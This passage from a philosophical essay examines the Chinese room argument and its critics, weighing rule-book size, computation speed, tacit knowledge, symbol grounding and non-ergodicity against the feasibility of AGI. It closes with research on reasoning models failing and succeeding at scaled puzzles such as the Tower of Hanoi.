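Levesque also considered whether the size of the grid matters. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 entries in all. The man uses it to add the numbers on his list one after another. Levesque thought this was still addition, because the man treats each ten-digit number as if it were a single digit. But if his only task were to add two ten-digit numbers, he could read the answer off the device without knowing how to add. Books B and C differ from Book A in that someone could easily adapt them to longer lists and longer numbers.

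Other small books might use stranger methods. Levesque answered that a man following any book too small to list the sums has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. If the method works for any list, he would call it addition, however odd it looked. In support, he cited a fast multiplication method, published in 1962, that looks quite unlike the school method but is still multiplication. Whether the book's method counts as addition depends partly on how one uses the word, but the claim that the book must contain some general procedure for getting sums right doesn't depend on that.

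### From sums to Chinese

Levesque was responding to Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which the man memorises the whole rule book and still knows no Chinese. Levesque denied that any book would allow this. He argued that a conversation on any subject is far more complicated than a sum, so if nobody can fake sums with a book that could exist, it would be odd if somebody could fake Chinese. He admitted that nobody knows what a rule book for Chinese would look like, and that we can only "wave our hands" about it. But he thought it was up to Searle to explain why Chinese would be easier to fake.

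A defender of Searle can accept all of this about sums. Levesque conceded that a man who memorises Book B may not realise he is adding numbers, since he may never have heard of addition and the book could disguise the digits as unfamiliar symbols. Levesque said such a man would still know how to add, but Searle would say he was in the same position as the man in the Chinese room, or as a desk adding machine.

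Knowing Chinese also differs from knowing how to add. Someone who can reliably turn lists of digits into their sums has most of what people mean by "knowing how to add". But knowing Chinese includes knowing that a certain word stands for hamburgers, and it isn't obvious that a procedure for producing good replies would teach anybody that. So Levesque's argument gives good reason to think that a usable rule book for Chinese would contain general procedures, but much less reason to think that the man who memorised it would know what the words meant.

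### Could the rule book still be too big?

A rule book that works out its answers might also be impossibly large, a possibility Aaronson (2011) considered in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He separated the question of whether anyone could write a program that passed a demanding Turing test from whether such a program would have a mind.

Aaronson used the lookup table to answer a common claim about the second question, that no program could pass the test even in principle. People exchange a limited amount of information before deciding that somebody is conscious, and Aaronson's generous limit is 10^20 bits. The number of possible conversations is then finite, so a table of suitable replies exists as a mathematical object, and a table is a kind of program. Anyone who still thinks that machines can't pass the test has to argue that passing would take too much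 time, memory or code.

Computer scientists distinguish between resources that grow exponentially and those that grow only polynomially. The table for Searle's room grows exponentially, because each extra character in a question multiplies its size by 3,000. With Book B, the man's work only about doubles when the list of numbers is twice as long. Aaronson said a critic could argue that computers can't pass the Turing test by supposing that every program able to pass it grows exponentially with the length of the test, as the table does. He saw no compelling evidence for this, and thought mathematicians had little hope of proving it even if it were true.

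Large language models are strong evidence that a program small enough to build can hold at least an ordinary conversation. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training, can converse fluently for far longer than the 37 seconds that Shieber estimated for a lookup table the size of the universe.

Aaronson also mentioned a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. This is a more serious worry for AGI, because developers have to find a program before they can run it. They have found programs that converse well, and the search was affordable. That does not prove they can find one for everything people do, but the Chinese room argument gives no reason to think they can't.

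Some of Searle's critics have gone further and argued that compactness is a sign of a mind. They accept that a giant table would understand nothing. But if a small program gave equally good answers, they say, we could explain it only by supposing that the program represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson found this "extremely interesting" but was reluctant to endorse it. It implies that a program could be conscious because it was efficient, while a less efficient program that gave exactly the same answers was not.

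Block also imagined a computer that simulates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. It solves the same equations over and over, so a long conversation need not require a bigger program than a short one. The computer would say whatever the person would say about philosophy, but Block thought it would be doing physics, not philosophy. Chalmers, who thinks a brain emulation would have a mind, might disagree. If Block is right, a program can avoid exponential growth without being intelligent.

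### Running a language model by hand

A large language model is a rule book that people have built, and in principle a man could follow it with pencil and paper. A model with 70 billion parameters, printed at 500 parameters to a page and 500 pages to a volume, would fill a library of 280,000 volumes, which is large but far smaller than the universe.

Speed is a bigger problem. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, so it performs about two operations per parameter. If the man does one operation every ten seconds and never sleeps, one token takes him

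70 × 10^9 parameters × 2 operations × 10 seconds = 1.4 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 44,000 years

The man would need about 44,000 years for each token of the question and 4.4 million years for a reply of 100 tokens. A computer that performs 10^14 operations a second could do the arithmetic for one token in about a thousandth of a second, which would make it 10^15 times as fast as the man. In the Churchlands' luminous room, the hand waving a magnet was too slow by roughly the same factor.

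The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Daniel Dennett as writing in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He called a creature "not practically intelligent", however complex it is, if it can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself. By this standard the man with the 280,000 volumes is not intelligent, because he could not process even the first word of the question within the questioner's lifetime. He would also fail to meet any definition of AGI based on useful work.

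Tim Maudlin replied in 1989 that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that Searle's claim was about understanding, not speed of thought. If humans met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, the humans would not conclude that they had never understood their own languages.

If eight billion people divided the operations equally and passed notes instantly, they could produce a token in about three minutes and a 100-token reply in about five hours. They would be following the same program as the man working alone. It would be strange if sharing the work produced an understanding of the reply that was absent when one man did it all.

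Dennett and Maudlin can both be right, because Dennett was writing about practical intelligence and Maudlin about thinking and consciousness. Searle's argument requires only a man who follows the program correctly and understands nothing. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* claims that the argument is pointless if the room is too slow or too fast, because nobody outside would mistake it for a Chinese speaker, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone being fooled.

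The room's slowness may still make it seem more mindless than it is, as Dennett and others suspected. But only the speed of real hardware matters for the feasibility of AGI, and a chip may be fast enough to run a program that would be hopelessly slow to work through by hand.

### Is the intelligence in the rule book?

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) argues that critics of the room have focused too much on who or what understands Chinese and too little on what the rule book must contain. In Choi's view, the intelligence is in the book. Whoever wrote it had to understand Chinese, but unlike Block's table, it supplies answers to questions its writer never considered.

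Choi's main argument is about arithmetic. People outside the room can ask, in Chinese, for the product of any two numbers. A finite book can't list the answers to infinitely many such questions, so it must contain a procedure for multiplying. Choi thought the same reasoning applied to geography, history and every other open-ended subject.

To measure how far a system goes beyond memorising, he defined its "intelligence density":

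intelligence density = log(number of independent outputs) ÷ length of the system's full description

Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. Choi estimated that a description of the school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits. With base-2 logarithms and lengths in bits, its density is about 0.08 for pairs of ten-digit numbers and about 8 for pairs of thousand-digit numbers, because the same 800 bits cover far more products. A table that stored a reply to every 100-word conversation would have a density of about 10^-400. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit.

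The argument from infinity is too strong as it stands. To pass for a native speaker, the room only needs to do as well as one, and few people could multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in conversation. But Choi also notes that a table covering any realistic range of conversation would be physically impossible, which is enough to show that the book must contain rules for working out some answers.

This does not show that the rule book must work out its replies well. According to Block, the conversation program ELIZA took only two hundred lines of code. It looked for key words, so someone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" would get one of its stock replies about fathers. If it found no key word, it used a remark such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" A very short rule book can therefore reply to every possible sentence without tracking what any sentence is about. But ELIZA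 seldom fooled people for long if they set out to test it. A rule book needs better rules than ELIZA's to give good answers to questions that nobody has stored.

Choi's definition of density leaves out the quality of the answers. He acknowledges that a source of truly random output technically meets his criterion for knowing. A program that repeats whatever anyone types apparently meets it too, because it is very short and has an unlimited number of independent outputs. Choi could say that this program knows how to repeat things, but then a high density shows only that a system generalises in some way, which is much less than general intelligence.

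Choi also claims to refute Searle's axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, at least for tasks whose answers someone can judge to be correct. For such tasks, he identifies meaning with choosing the right operations and putting them in the right order. Searle would reject that identification, since the man in the room can carry out the right operations in the right order and still not know what a hamburger is. Choi concedes that he is offering a rival view, which does not refute Searle on Searle's own assumptions. He excludes consciousness from his definition and leaves understanding, which he distinguishes from knowing, to later work.

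### What a machine of a possible size has to do

A general machine will face far more situations than it can store responses to. It therefore has to store something much shorter than a list of responses and compute the right response from that, quickly enough to be useful. So a clerk who only looks up ready-made answers could never be generally intelligent in the real world.

This gives some support to the necessity premise if "understanding" means functional understanding. The most obvious way to answer new questions well from a limited store is to have internal structure that tracks the subject, as Book B tracks addition. But this doesn't prove the premise, because a large enough collection of shortcuts might work better than anyone expects, and researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out what they contain.

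None of this shows that compression is understanding in Searle's sense. The man who runs a language model by hand uses a compact program rather than a lookup table, but after 44,000 years of arithmetic he would have produced one token and would not know what it meant. Searle and his opponents could accept all the same calculations about size and speed, and he could still say that nothing in the room understands Chinese while they say that the whole system does. Either way, a machine needs good procedures to be small enough and fast enough, and a program can supply them.

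## Who argues that general intelligence needs understanding, and why?

Several writers argue that machines will always fall short of people because they lack understanding, or something close to it, such as skill or a connection to the world. If any of them is right, Searle's argument gains the premise it lacks, that general intelligence requires understanding or something like it. Most of them also predict what machines will be unable to do, so a machine could prove them wrong by doing it, though that would not prove Searle wrong.

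### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, eight years before Searle's paper, so his argument owes nothing to the Chinese room. He had in mind programs that, like Schank's, store facts about the world and rules for using them. He argued roughly as follows:

1. To act sensibly, a person has to notice which facts matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past races and its jockey. But sometimes the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner.
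2. A program cannot check every fact it stores, so it needs rules about which facts are relevant.
3. Those rules have exceptions too, so the program needs more rules about when to apply them, and so on without end.
4. People avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out before they have considered any rule.
5. Therefore a computer that has only facts and rules cannot match people.

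With his brother Stuart, Dreyfus also argued that people start with rules and stop relying on them as they become experts. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, illustrate this with nursing. A new nurse works through a checklist of vital signs, while an experienced one notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register it. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that experts analyse and search far more than the Dreyfuses allow.

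Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project, which tried to give computers common sense by having people enter it as explicit statements. After forty years it had 25 million entries, and expert systems still lacked common sense. But according to Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, Dreyfus also made the stronger claim that computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. Companies such as Waymo now carry passengers in driverless cars.

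A computer can have a skill even if nobody can write the rules for it, because engineers can let a machine learn from examples instead. *AI and Tacit Knowledge* (2021), a blog post that quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, reports that Geoffrey Hinton jokingly called the older method of writing rules by hand "Intelligent Design". The 280,000 volumes that Searle's man would need to run a language model by hand contain rules for multiplying and adding 70 billion numbers. Nobody chose those numbers one by one or wrote a rule about which facts matter in a horse race.

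The Dreyfus brothers anticipated this reply. In 1988 they accepted that a neural network might learn without rules, but doubted that it would generalise as people do unless it had a similar body and similar needs. This more cautious claim is about how machines learn, and researchers could test it by checking whether networks without bodies generalise wrongly from their examples. It gives no reason to think that a network with a body would fail.

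### Tacit knowledge and the written record

Peter Denning, a computer scientist known for his work on computer memory, has turned a similar argument against neural networks. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, a book with a chapter called "The AGI Illusion", blames Turing for the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes him at length. His argument has four steps:

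1. A computer can process only what has a physical form that it can recognise, such as a string of bits.
2. Tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, resists being encoded in this way. Denning calls this "the representation problem".
3. Human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge. Denning includes common sense, everyday dealings with other people, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture.
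4. Therefore computers will not reach human-level general intelligence.

Denning makes this argument without relying on Searle. He and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse had already applied it to LLMs in *Can Machines Be in Language?*, a column in Communications of the ACM. They reasoned that people are mostly unaware of their tacit knowledge and so cannot write about it, and that LLMs learn from what people have written. They concluded that it "seems unlikely" that an LLM could infer what nobody has recorded.

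But people's writing can contain evidence of knowledge they cannot describe. English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. They follow it in almost everything they write, so a machine that learns to predict their writing will learn to follow it too. Much of what people know about tact or sarcasm may also show up in how they write to each other, even though no manual explains it.

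Other knowledge is barely recorded in text. Denning's example is a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music. But sensors could record the speed and pressure of the violinist's bow. Denning considers a robot that observes and imitates skilled people, and objects that it could not grasp how the musician feels while playing. That is a different objection, because an audience could enjoy the robot's performance whether or not the robot felt anything.

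Denning also says that neural networks will develop their own tacit knowledge, which people cannot read. If so, a computer can have knowledge that nobody put into words, and his second step applies only to human tacit knowledge. He would then have to explain why a machine needs human tacit knowledge to do the same work. His examples suggest a reason, since a machine that negotiates or teaches has to deal with people. But it needs to predict people well enough for the job, and Denning has not shown that its own tacit knowledge would be inadequate for this.

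Denning's prediction is unclear. The book says LLMs will not "attain the objective of the Turing test", which he describes as showing thought indistinguishable from human thought. The earlier column says some of them "can now pass the Turing test". Both statements can be true if a machine can pass the test without thinking, but then his prediction is about thought, and a machine's performance could not refute it.

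Rousse has since accepted a good deal about what AI can do. He and Scapini write that AI "now enables novices to produce expert-level outputs" without the usual training, and they compare it to a lift that takes people straight to the upper floors. They still want a person to judge the work and take responsibility for it, and they argue that people lose the chance to develop that judgment when AI does the junior jobs. Their worry about how people will learn is serious, but it is compatible with machines doing most of what experts do.

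The sociologist Harry Collins argues that the missing knowledge comes from belonging to a social group rather than from having a body. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins sent some gravitational wave physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. One of them said its author, a physics professor, "knows how to write a scientific paper", but they all recognised the paper as fringe science and ignored it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the paper reminded them of other cranky attacks on relativity. Physicists acquire this kind of judgment largely by talking to one another, and an LLM has no access to those conversations. Collins and Thorne therefore expect LLMs to be unreliable at the frontier of a science, where the experts have not yet written down what they think.

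Collins and Thorne also discuss an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but LLMs were solving it about a year later. Collins and Thorne credit the change to new human writing about the altered puzzle or to manual corrections, not to better reasoning. But no result could count in the machines' favour if every failure shows that they lack intelligence and every later success shows only that people have written more.

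Collins and Thorne then devised a new variant, which is a fairer test because nobody had written about it. The LLMs' answers were very different from people's, but Collins and Thorne expect LLMs to catch up on this variant too. They are predicting that machines will lag behind human experts, which is much less of an obstacle than a permanent limit. The lag might shrink if machines had access to more of the conversations. Collins and Thorne don't claim to know the future, and they point out that critics had declared most of AI's breakthroughs impossible.

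### Words defined only by other words

Stevan Harnad started from Searle's room in "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), where he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese with nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese words, and never to what any of them means. Someone who already speaks English might decipher the language with enough effort, as archaeologists have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would have no known meanings to work from.

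Harnad concluded that a mind has to connect some of its symbols to things directly, through the senses. A child learns by sight to tell horses from other animals and to recognise stripes. If somebody then tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can recognise the first zebra she meets. The word "zebra" gets its meaning from "horse" and "stripes", which are already grounded in what she has seen.

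This is mainly an argument about meaning, but Harnad also made a claim about performance. He proposed a "Total Turing Test", in which a machine must do everything people can do with objects as well as with words. A machine with no senses or limbs fails that test because it cannot handle objects. He suspected that it would also fail a purely written test if the test went on long enough, since people draw on what they have seen and handled when they talk.

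Harnad recommended the obvious remedy, which is to give the machine senses, and he thought this would also put it beyond the reach of Searle's argument. The man in the room can take over a computer's work because symbol manipulation is the same whoever does it. But a camera turns light into signals, which is not symbol manipulation. If the man leaves that job to the camera, he is no longer doing everything the machine does, and if he does it with his own eyes, he will see the horse. Searle would still have denied that seeing horses through a camera amounts to understanding, but Harnad's point is that the Chinese room does not prove him right.

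The performance of LLMs counts against Harnad's suspicion about written tests. Harnad, a defender of grounding, had expected poor performance. In "Language Writ Large" (2024), he said that everyone should be surprised at how much ChatGPT can do with text alone, and he offered some guesses about why. He still held that it does not understand what it writes.

### The octopus and the bear

Computational linguists know a more recent version of the grounding argument as the octopus test. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to convey with it, so understanding a sentence means working out that intention. That intention usually concerns something outside language, such as a coconut. A language model learns only from the form of sentences, which does not include the things they are about, so Bender and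 Koller conclude that it cannot learn meaning.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes an expert at predicting how B will reply to A. Eventually it cuts B off and answers A itself. Bender and Koller predicted how it would do:

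- **Small talk.** The octopus gets by, because the islanders have had many such conversations and A isn't listening for mistakes.
- **The coconut catapult.** A invents a catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks B how it works out. The octopus cannot build one or tell what the words refer to. It might escape detection by replying with general praise, but it has nothing useful to say.
- **The bear.** An angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means, and here it fails.

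In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave a similar message about the bear to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and its replies were useless. It also couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no model that learned from form alone could.

The prediction about arithmetic failed the same year, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in its tests right after seeing a few examples, though it did badly on five-digit ones. Later chatbots also handle the other two prompts. They typically tell someone facing a bear not to run and to use the sticks to look bigger, and they can suggest improvements to a catapult.

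Bender and Koller could fairly reply that these chatbots are not much like the octopus. The octopus had heard only two people's messages, while an LLM has been trained on a lot of text about bears, so the emergency is not really new to the LLM. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and many recent ones on pictures, so they no longer learn from form alone. But the original claim was about what any amount of form could teach in principle, and GPT-3 learned to do arithmetic from text before OpenAI gave it any training on ratings or pictures.

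The claim that the octopus doesn't know what its messages mean still stands. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) separates this claim from the predictions by changing the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. Even then, it argues, the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own. This version is essentially the Chinese room argument, and it makes no prediction about what a language model will get wrong.

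Critics have also objected to the definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if understanding means connecting forms to intentions, systems that deal only with form fail to understand *by definition*. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) gives an example of why this failure may reveal little about a system's ability. Suppose a translation program has "a rich, structured internal model of the world" and uses it to interpret every sentence. The program would have a great deal of functional understanding, but if it developed that model entirely from language, it would still work without reference to meaning on a definition like Bender and Koller's.

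There is also some evidence that a machine learns more about the world from text than the octopus story suggests. Language models represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings, and vision models do the same for pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can closely align text embeddings with image embeddings learned separately. Roughly, the pattern of similarities among words resembles the pattern among pictures of the things they name. Researchers usually need some matched words and pictures to find the transformation, so some grounding is still necessary, but the result suggests that a little may be enough.

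If lack of grounding does turn out to limit what language models can do, engineers won't have to start again to fix it, because they can add to existing models. In 2022, DeepMind built Flamingo, which answered questions about pictures, by adding new components to a language model without changing the model's parameters. That same year, Google's SayCan used a language model to choose a robot's next step, while a separate component estimated whether the robot could carry it out.

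### From the Chinese room to stupid machines

Mark Bishop, a British cognitive scientist, relies directly on the Chinese room. His paper "Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It" (2021) begins with AI's mistakes, such as crashes by self-driving cars and racist remarks by chatbots. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had blamed such mistakes on learning systems that merely fit curves to data. Such a system could learn that storms follow when a barometer falls, without learning that pushing the needle down will not cause a storm. Pearl's remedy was to give machines causal models, which represent what would happen if somebody intervened.

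Bishop thinks this will not work, because a machine that only computes cannot understand anything, including causes. His reasoning comes to this:

1. Running a program is never enough for understanding.
2. AI systems do nothing relevant except run programs.
3. Therefore they understand nothing.
4. They make mistakes of this kind because they understand nothing.
5. Therefore programs with causal models will go on making them.

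The fourth step applies the necessity premise to errors, and the Chinese room doesn't support it. If the man's lack of understanding doesn't make his answers worse, Bishop needs some other reason to think that a self-driving car's lack of understanding makes it crash. A car may crash because it has seen too few overturned lorries, and its makers can correct that without giving it understanding.

Bishop adds two arguments to Searle's. In one, his own "Dancing with Pixies", he argues that if running the right program were enough for consciousness, a rock would be conscious too, because one can match the rock's changing states to the program's steps. This resembles Searle's claim about the wall that runs WordStar, and critics make the same reply. The argument is also about consciousness, so we would learn nothing about crashes by accepting it.

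The other argument does concern ability. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so no computer could do everything they do. If this were right, it would limit machines whether or not the Chinese room argument succeeds. But a mathematician can be sure that the statement is true only if she knows that the system is consistent, and she may have no way of knowing that about a system as complicated as her own brain. Turing considered an earlier version of the argument in 1950 and answered that nobody had shown that the human intellect is free of the same limits.

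A fair test of Bishop's prediction would compare how well machines with and without good causal models answer questions about the effects of interventions. Pearl would expect the machines with good causal models to do better. If they did, Bishop could still deny that they understood causes, but he would have to give up the idea that causal reasoning cannot fix the mistakes.

### Is the mind too complex to model?

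Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have the boldest conclusion of all, that AGI is impossible and not just a long way off. They also rely least on understanding. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, published in October 2026, they argue as follows:

1. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, which is the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
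3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces, such as open-ended dialogue and adapting to new situations.

To support the third step, they use the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at once. They borrow an example of a process that isn't from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average over all possible gamblers grows:

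(1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% per round

But a single gambler who keeps playing experiences a different rate:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5% per round

Almost every gambler is eventually ruined, even though their average wealth grows. Averages over a population can therefore be a poor guide to what will happen to one person.

Machine learning has a related difficulty. Developers estimate a model's future errors from its average error on examples. The estimate is reliable if the future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say human life keeps producing cases from new distributions, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance afterwards.

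Landgrebe and Smith are right that learning from the past does not guarantee success in new situations, but a machine can do well without a guarantee. People also learn from a limited past and meet situations unlike any before. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains can respond adequately in such situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So a non-ergodic world does not prevent a physical system from acting intelligently, and they need a further reason why a computer could not do so too.

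A very simple program can handle the gambling example, even though the process is non-ergodic. If the gambler bets only a quarter of his wealth in each round, his wealth is multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9. Since √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006, he now gains about 0.6% per round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the example is much more regular than real complex systems. But it shows that being non-ergodic does not by itself put a process beyond a computer, so their argument has to rest on the claim that life lacks usable regularities. If life lacked them completely, people could not cope with it either.

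The first step can also mislead, because a program has to implement some mathematical procedure but need not model the human organism. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess without modelling him. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to rule out every procedure that gets results as good as people's, including ones that work quite differently from how people do.

#### Their replies on physics and benchmarks

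The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. The argument from physics against Landgrebe and Smith relies on this principle. They accept that the mind is physical, but they reply that the principle is a conjecture and that using it would require equations and starting conditions for about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment.

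Their second reply is good, because the possibility of a simulation in principle is very little evidence that anyone will build it. Chalmers's argument about brain emulation faces a milder form of the same problem. Their third reply is weak, because no human brain can predict an open environment either, and a simulation connected to suitable senses and limbs would presumably cope about as well as the person it copied. They also note, correctly, that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs but that this does not show that training will find the right one, which leaves open what training can find.

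Landgrebe and Smith are just as sceptical of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce parts of the official solutions from memory. Memorisation can raise a model's score above its real ability, whereas a test that rejects correct answers lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad benchmarks do not show that AGI is impossible, and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent cheating.

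Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training material. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed. There are so many possible sentences that almost any paragraph a user types is new, and LLMs routinely answer such paragraphs. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new *kinds* of problem, which is a more interesting prediction. But they would have to say in advance what counts as a new kind, or else they could classify any problem a machine solved as an old kind.

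### What would satisfy these writers but not Searle?

A robot might satisfy Harnad but not Searle, which suggests that they mean different things by "understanding". Harnad wants a machine to connect its symbols to things through its senses. A robot that learned to recognise horses and stripes, and then picked out its first zebra from a description, would meet that requirement. Searle imagined a robot with a camera and said that it understood nothing.

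The same goes for skill. A car that drives safely through an unfamiliar city has the ability that Dreyfus thought computers could never have, and Searle granted that such a car could exist without being conscious. The same is true of Pearl's causal models. A man could work through the calculations by hand and derive the symbols for "pushing the barometer needle will not bring rain" without knowing that they were about weather. If a program coped with one new kind of situation after another, Landgrebe and Smith would be wrong about AGI however the program worked inside, but Searle's position would be unaffected.

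So these writers require things that a machine could have and still, in Searle's view, lack understanding. His argument gives no reason to think that machines can't acquire them. Some may be hard to acquire, and one could reasonably expect AGI to take longer because robots learn slowly or because experts keep so much of what they know to themselves. But that expectation depends on evidence about robots and experts, not on Searle's argument.

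Other writers do mean something close to what Searle meant by understanding. Bishop does, and so does Denning when he says that a robot cannot grasp how a violinist feels. Denning and Rousse also write that machines "do not and cannot care", and that they can produce the words of a commitment but cannot make one. It is much harder to infer from these claims that a machine would fail at a task, because a machine that cares about nothing might still track every deadline and deliver the work.

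Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that LLMs cannot make commitments because they have no standing in the human practice of holding one another to account. He says that this holds "independently of capability", so it would also be true of a more powerful model. His argument therefore doesn't limit how capable LLMs can become.

Someone could try to connect the two senses by arguing that a machine will never have enough skill or grounding unless it also understands in Searle's sense. Evolution might offer some support, since the only creatures known to have general intelligence are also conscious. But they are also all made of cells, and that doesn't show that a machine without cells can't have the same skills. Anyone making this argument would have to explain what consciousness contributes to skill, and either explain why machines have acquired so many skills without it or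 accept that some of them are already conscious.

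## What do the failures and successes of AI systems up to late 2026 show?

If general intelligence requires understanding, and programs have none, AI systems should stop improving short of what people can do. In 2025 several research teams reported what looked like signs of this. They found that language models failed at puzzles with simple rules, misapplied concepts they could define, and predicted the paths of planets without learning the law of gravity. Since then models have become much better at tasks that researchers chose because machines were bad at them, and some have proved theorems that no person had proved.

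### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The team, at Apple, used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as they get bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with the help of a third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes

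2^n − 1 moves

so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may stay with whom.

The team ran each puzzle 25 times at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell almost to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi they began to fail at about eight disks. Near that point they wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had plenty of tokens left. Telling them the method didn't help, even though following a method should be easier than finding one.

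A sudden collapse need not mean that a model has lost its grasp of the puzzle, because a small, constant error rate has the same effect. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are:

chance of a perfect solution = 0.99^(number of moves)

The chance is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. But the number of moves doesn't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower, yet it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, the models were relying more on familiar examples than on the rules.

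*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) found that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Lawsen also argued that models give up on long puzzles because writing out every move takes too many tokens, about 330,000 for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote one that worked, though there were only a few trials. Many textbooks contain such a program, so the models may have remembered it. The token limit also can't explain why models start failing at eight disks, which need only about 2,500 tokens.

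Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing. But when the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. Much of the earlier River Crossing failure therefore came from including unsolvable puzzles in the test, but the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was real.

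A few months later, engineers found a way around the difficulty. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took a tower of 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves, and asked a small language model for one move at a time. For each move, their system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, which is the worst case,

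chance of choosing the right move = p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the system would choose wrongly about once in 100 million moves, so it would have a 99% chance of finishing the tower without a mistake. The real system did finish without one, which shows that a model's unreliability over long tasks need not limit what people can build with it. The engineers had divided the task into steps themselves, though, and the result doesn't show that anything in the system understood the puzzle.

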